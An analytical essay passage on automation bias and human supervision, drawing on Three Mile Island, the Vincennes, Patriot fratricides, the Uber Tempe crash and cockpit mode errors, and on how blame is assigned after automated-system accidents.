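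The operators relied on the light and thought the valve was closed, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. No instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a separate vessel. They cut back the emergency cooling that would have kept the accident minor, and part of the core melted.

The operators could have discovered their mistake from other indications, but these were hard to pick out. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the President's Commission noted that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even in normal running. A lit alarm therefore did not mean that anything had just gone wrong. The panel showed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but not that the two together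 meant the water was turning to steam.

The operators also missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. According to the commission's report, as quoted in Physics Today, a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find and open the valves.

The commission suspected that the designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much. In a small, slow leak, operators have time to improve or worsen the outcome, but the control room gave them little help in handling one.

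### The wrong aircraft and the wrong beacon

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing in its usual corridor, but the crew told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between the captain first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

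Cummings and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to anchoring, since the crew decided early that the aircraft was a fighter and discounted later evidence. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, traces the error about height to reassigned track numbers. The ship's computer had matched the airliner to a track from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, and adopted the frigate's number for it, 4131. It then gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he received correctly described the jet rather than the airliner.

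The reassigned number explains that report, but not why nobody noticed that the ship's own radar showed track 4131 climbing. Anchoring may be the reason. The crew had already linked the airliner to a military identification signal, which probably came from a fighter on the ground at the airliner's departure airport. A sailor checked the timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the airliner had left 27 minutes late and the airports were in different time zones. By the time the captain asked about 4474, the crew had several apparent reasons to expect a fighter.

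The captain of the frigate Sides watched the same aircraft on a less advanced radar and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. It was climbing steadily, emitted no fighter radar signals, and did not react when the frigate pointed its missile radar at it. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more capable system gave its crew better information.

The first error in the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995 was an instruction given to the aircraft's computer. The crew were running late and accepted an unfamiliar approach. The captain entered the letter R for a radio beacon called Rozo and chose the first entry on the computer's list, which was a different beacon 132 miles to the north-east. The aircraft turned towards it. The pilots realised something was wrong, took over and turned back towards Cali, but there were now mountains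 in the way. All but four of the people on board died.

Cummings and colleagues attribute the accident partly to automation bias, because the pilots kept relying on the computer after it had become confusing. This explanation fits the later part of the flight better than the original mistake. According to the Colombian inquiry, the chart gave R as Rozo's code, but the computer stored Rozo under its full name. The captain entered the code shown on the chart. The remaining safeguard was to check the new route on the map display before accepting it, but both pilots were busy preparing to land.

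The Australian case of 29 October 1998 shows that a supervisor can understand a problem and later overlook it. Two Boeing 737s were on routes that would bring them into conflict at 37,000 feet. Cummings and colleagues report that a controller and a supervisor noticed this 90 minutes ahead and marked it for later action. Traffic then increased, and a third controller came to help but had to work out what all the aircraft were doing while dealing with them. Everyone overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft reported it. The two came closer than the rules allowed but did not collide.

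The controllers' situation awareness was excellent at first, so a reminder 20 minutes before the conflict would probably have helped them more than a better radar picture or an extra colleague.

### Two friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In an Army study of the shootdowns, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

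The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, notes that the nine enemy missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights. The two fatal mistakes amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements. The second rate is much higher because real targets were rare, as with the motor alarm in the earlier example.

In the first shootdown, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The symbol was actually tracking a British Tornado descending to land in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself, received no reply and fired.

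The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification check, and its computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little outside information. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

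Commanders then tried to ensure a second look before any launch, but their precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them, but the first launcher to become ready would fire because the battery was in automatic mode. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18.

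According to Cummings and colleagues, there are about 15 seconds to veto a launch in automatic mode. That is too little time to ask another unit what it can see, and in this case the officer first had to realise that the order had started a launch.

Both crews saw their targets on the screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol promptly and believed it, which is a problem of judgement and training more than of vigilance. The general who requested Hawley's study had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports that training had consisted largely of rote drills, that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and that earlier tests had revealed the system's identification errors but had not changed training much.

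The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be there, and failing to fire could let a missile destroy a city. Management by exception made sense under those conditions, but the balance of risks was very different in the crowded airspace over Kuwait.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley's findings suggest that this would achieve little without better training, because operators who cannot judge the computer's answer will tend to approve it. Training improved slowly. The Army Research Laboratory reported that units training on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 were completing the exercises without meeting the standards for individual and crew performance.

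CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. The comparison supports Hawley's emphasis on training and practice, but the Vincennes also carried Aegis, so the Navy's approach had not always prevented such mistakes.

### A test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

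The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. Emergency braking therefore depended entirely on the driver, but the car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car the previous autumn, so nobody was there to notice that the driver had stopped watching.

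### Pilots who were surprised

The order to bring the launchers to ready was a mode error, because it would have been harmless in any mode but automatic. Such errors are possible whenever a command has different effects in different modes. In 1992, an Airbus A320 descended much too fast towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators thought it most likely that the pilots had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same "33" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the descent rate that angle would have produced.

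Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s, described a second kind of mode error that is harder to prevent. The automation can change mode without a command from the pilot when it reaches a target height or a limit, and the pilot may not notice. Pilots cannot catch this by checking their own commands. They have to track what the automation is doing and know what conditions will make it change modes.

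Accidents cannot show how common such confusion is, so researchers have asked pilots. Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA in the late 1980s, found that the automation still surprised about 55 per cent of them after they had flown the aircraft for more than a year. He reported that pilots often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods obtained similar results from Boeing 737 pilots in 1992.

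The 55 per cent share shows that surprise was widespread, but not how often it happened or whether it mattered. In 2017, Karel Hurts and Robert de Boer asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about both. Their answers implied about three surprises a year for each pilot, which for a short-haul pilot who makes 400 flights a year is fewer than one flight in 100. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises led to an unsafe or unwanted aircraft state.

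These numbers depend on pilots' memories and on what each pilot counts as a surprise. They also leave out mode changes that pilots never noticed, which are the most dangerous kind. But they show that the confusion described in accident reports also occurs on ordinary flights, usually without harm, so it isn't limited to a few bad crews.

### Who takes the blame

Some investigators of Three Mile Island called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept their error as the fundamental cause. It thought the training, the confusing procedures and the control room made an accident like this "eventually inevitable".

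Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its makers.

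Several cases fit her argument. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown, because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John McCain hit a tanker in 2017, and the Navy at first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software, and argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to many such accidents. In Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

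But investigations do not always blame the person nearest the accident. The Navy's investigation of the Vincennes found that the ship's captain had acted prudently on the information available, and he later received a medal for that tour of duty. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Defense Secretary asked to have the one resulting administrative censure withdrawn. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US military also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and stressed the aircraft's faulty transponder. In both cases, blaming the crew would have reflected badly on the service that trained them.

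In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The car was on Autopilot when it ran through a junction and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had a foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

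There are good reasons to hold supervisors responsible for part of an accident. The Tempe driver was paid to watch the road, could have seen the danger through the windscreen, and had agreed not to use a phone. Supervisors would have less reason to be careful if they could never be held at fault. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission. This result is more encouraging than that of the trial with professional pilots described earlier. Cummings and colleagues also cite evidence that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and suggest that people may come to see the computer as another member of the group.

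A supervisor's responsibility should depend on what they could see, what they could do about it, and how long they had. By that standard, the Tempe driver bears more responsibility than the reactor operators, who had a misleading display, or the Patriot officer, who had seconds to discover the effect of a routine order. Uber also bears much of the responsibility because it chose to use one driver instead of two and to rely on that driver alone for emergency braking, and punishing only the driver would not have changed either decision.

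The families do not always want the operators punished. In a 2004 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the father of the F/A-18's pilot, himself a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which affects what looks obvious to them. They know which of the 100 alarms mattered, while the operators had to work that out during the accident. Hawley thinks the Army board made the mistake of relying on hindsight when it decided that the officer should have recognised the false missile track in time.

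Warnings written before an accident are better evidence because their authors did not know the outcome. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the reactor's supplier described an earlier incident in which operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident and urged the company to send clear instructions, but it never did.

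Hawley had also warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and says that a member of the investigating team told him his paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), came out after the shootdowns, so readers cannot use it to check exactly what the first draft said. No one knows how many similar warnings were never followed by an accident.

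Early accounts can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Pentagon first described Flight 655 as diving outside its corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, but the Pentagon's own investigation later found that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Even an official inquiry may be incomplete or lack independence. The Navy conducted its own investigation of the Vincennes, and the first public version of its report left out the ship's presence in Iranian waters.

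Comparing inquiries helps with this problem. The US announcement about the Tornado emphasised the aircraft's transponder, whereas the British inquiry also listed the Patriot's missile criteria, training, rules, communications and codes. Someone who read only the US announcement would probably repair transponders and leave the rest unchanged.

The most serious limitation of this evidence, as of Strauch's collection of accidents, is that it leaves out the errors that supervisors caught in time. If crews catch 999 of every 1,000 wrong waypoints, an inquiry into the remaining one will still find a crew that did not check. The Australian conflict was partly caught, and it came to light because the crew of one aircraft noticed what the controllers had forgotten. If the controllers had remembered ten minutes earlier, there would have been nothing to investigate.

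Some rescues are dramatic enough to prompt a full inquiry. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst apart soon after take-off from Singapore, damaging the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The flight computers produced dozens of warnings, each with its own checklist, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the pilots took about 50 minutes to work through them. Some checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, but the pilots decided against it because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. They landed safely, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

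Like the operators at Three Mile Island, these pilots faced a flood of warnings about a failure that nobody had trained them for. But the aircraft could still fly, which gave them time to think, and the cockpit had five pilots instead of the normal two or three because two were there to carry out checks. One rescue doesn't show how often a normal crew would have managed as well, but a computer that carried out its own checklists would have moved the fuel.
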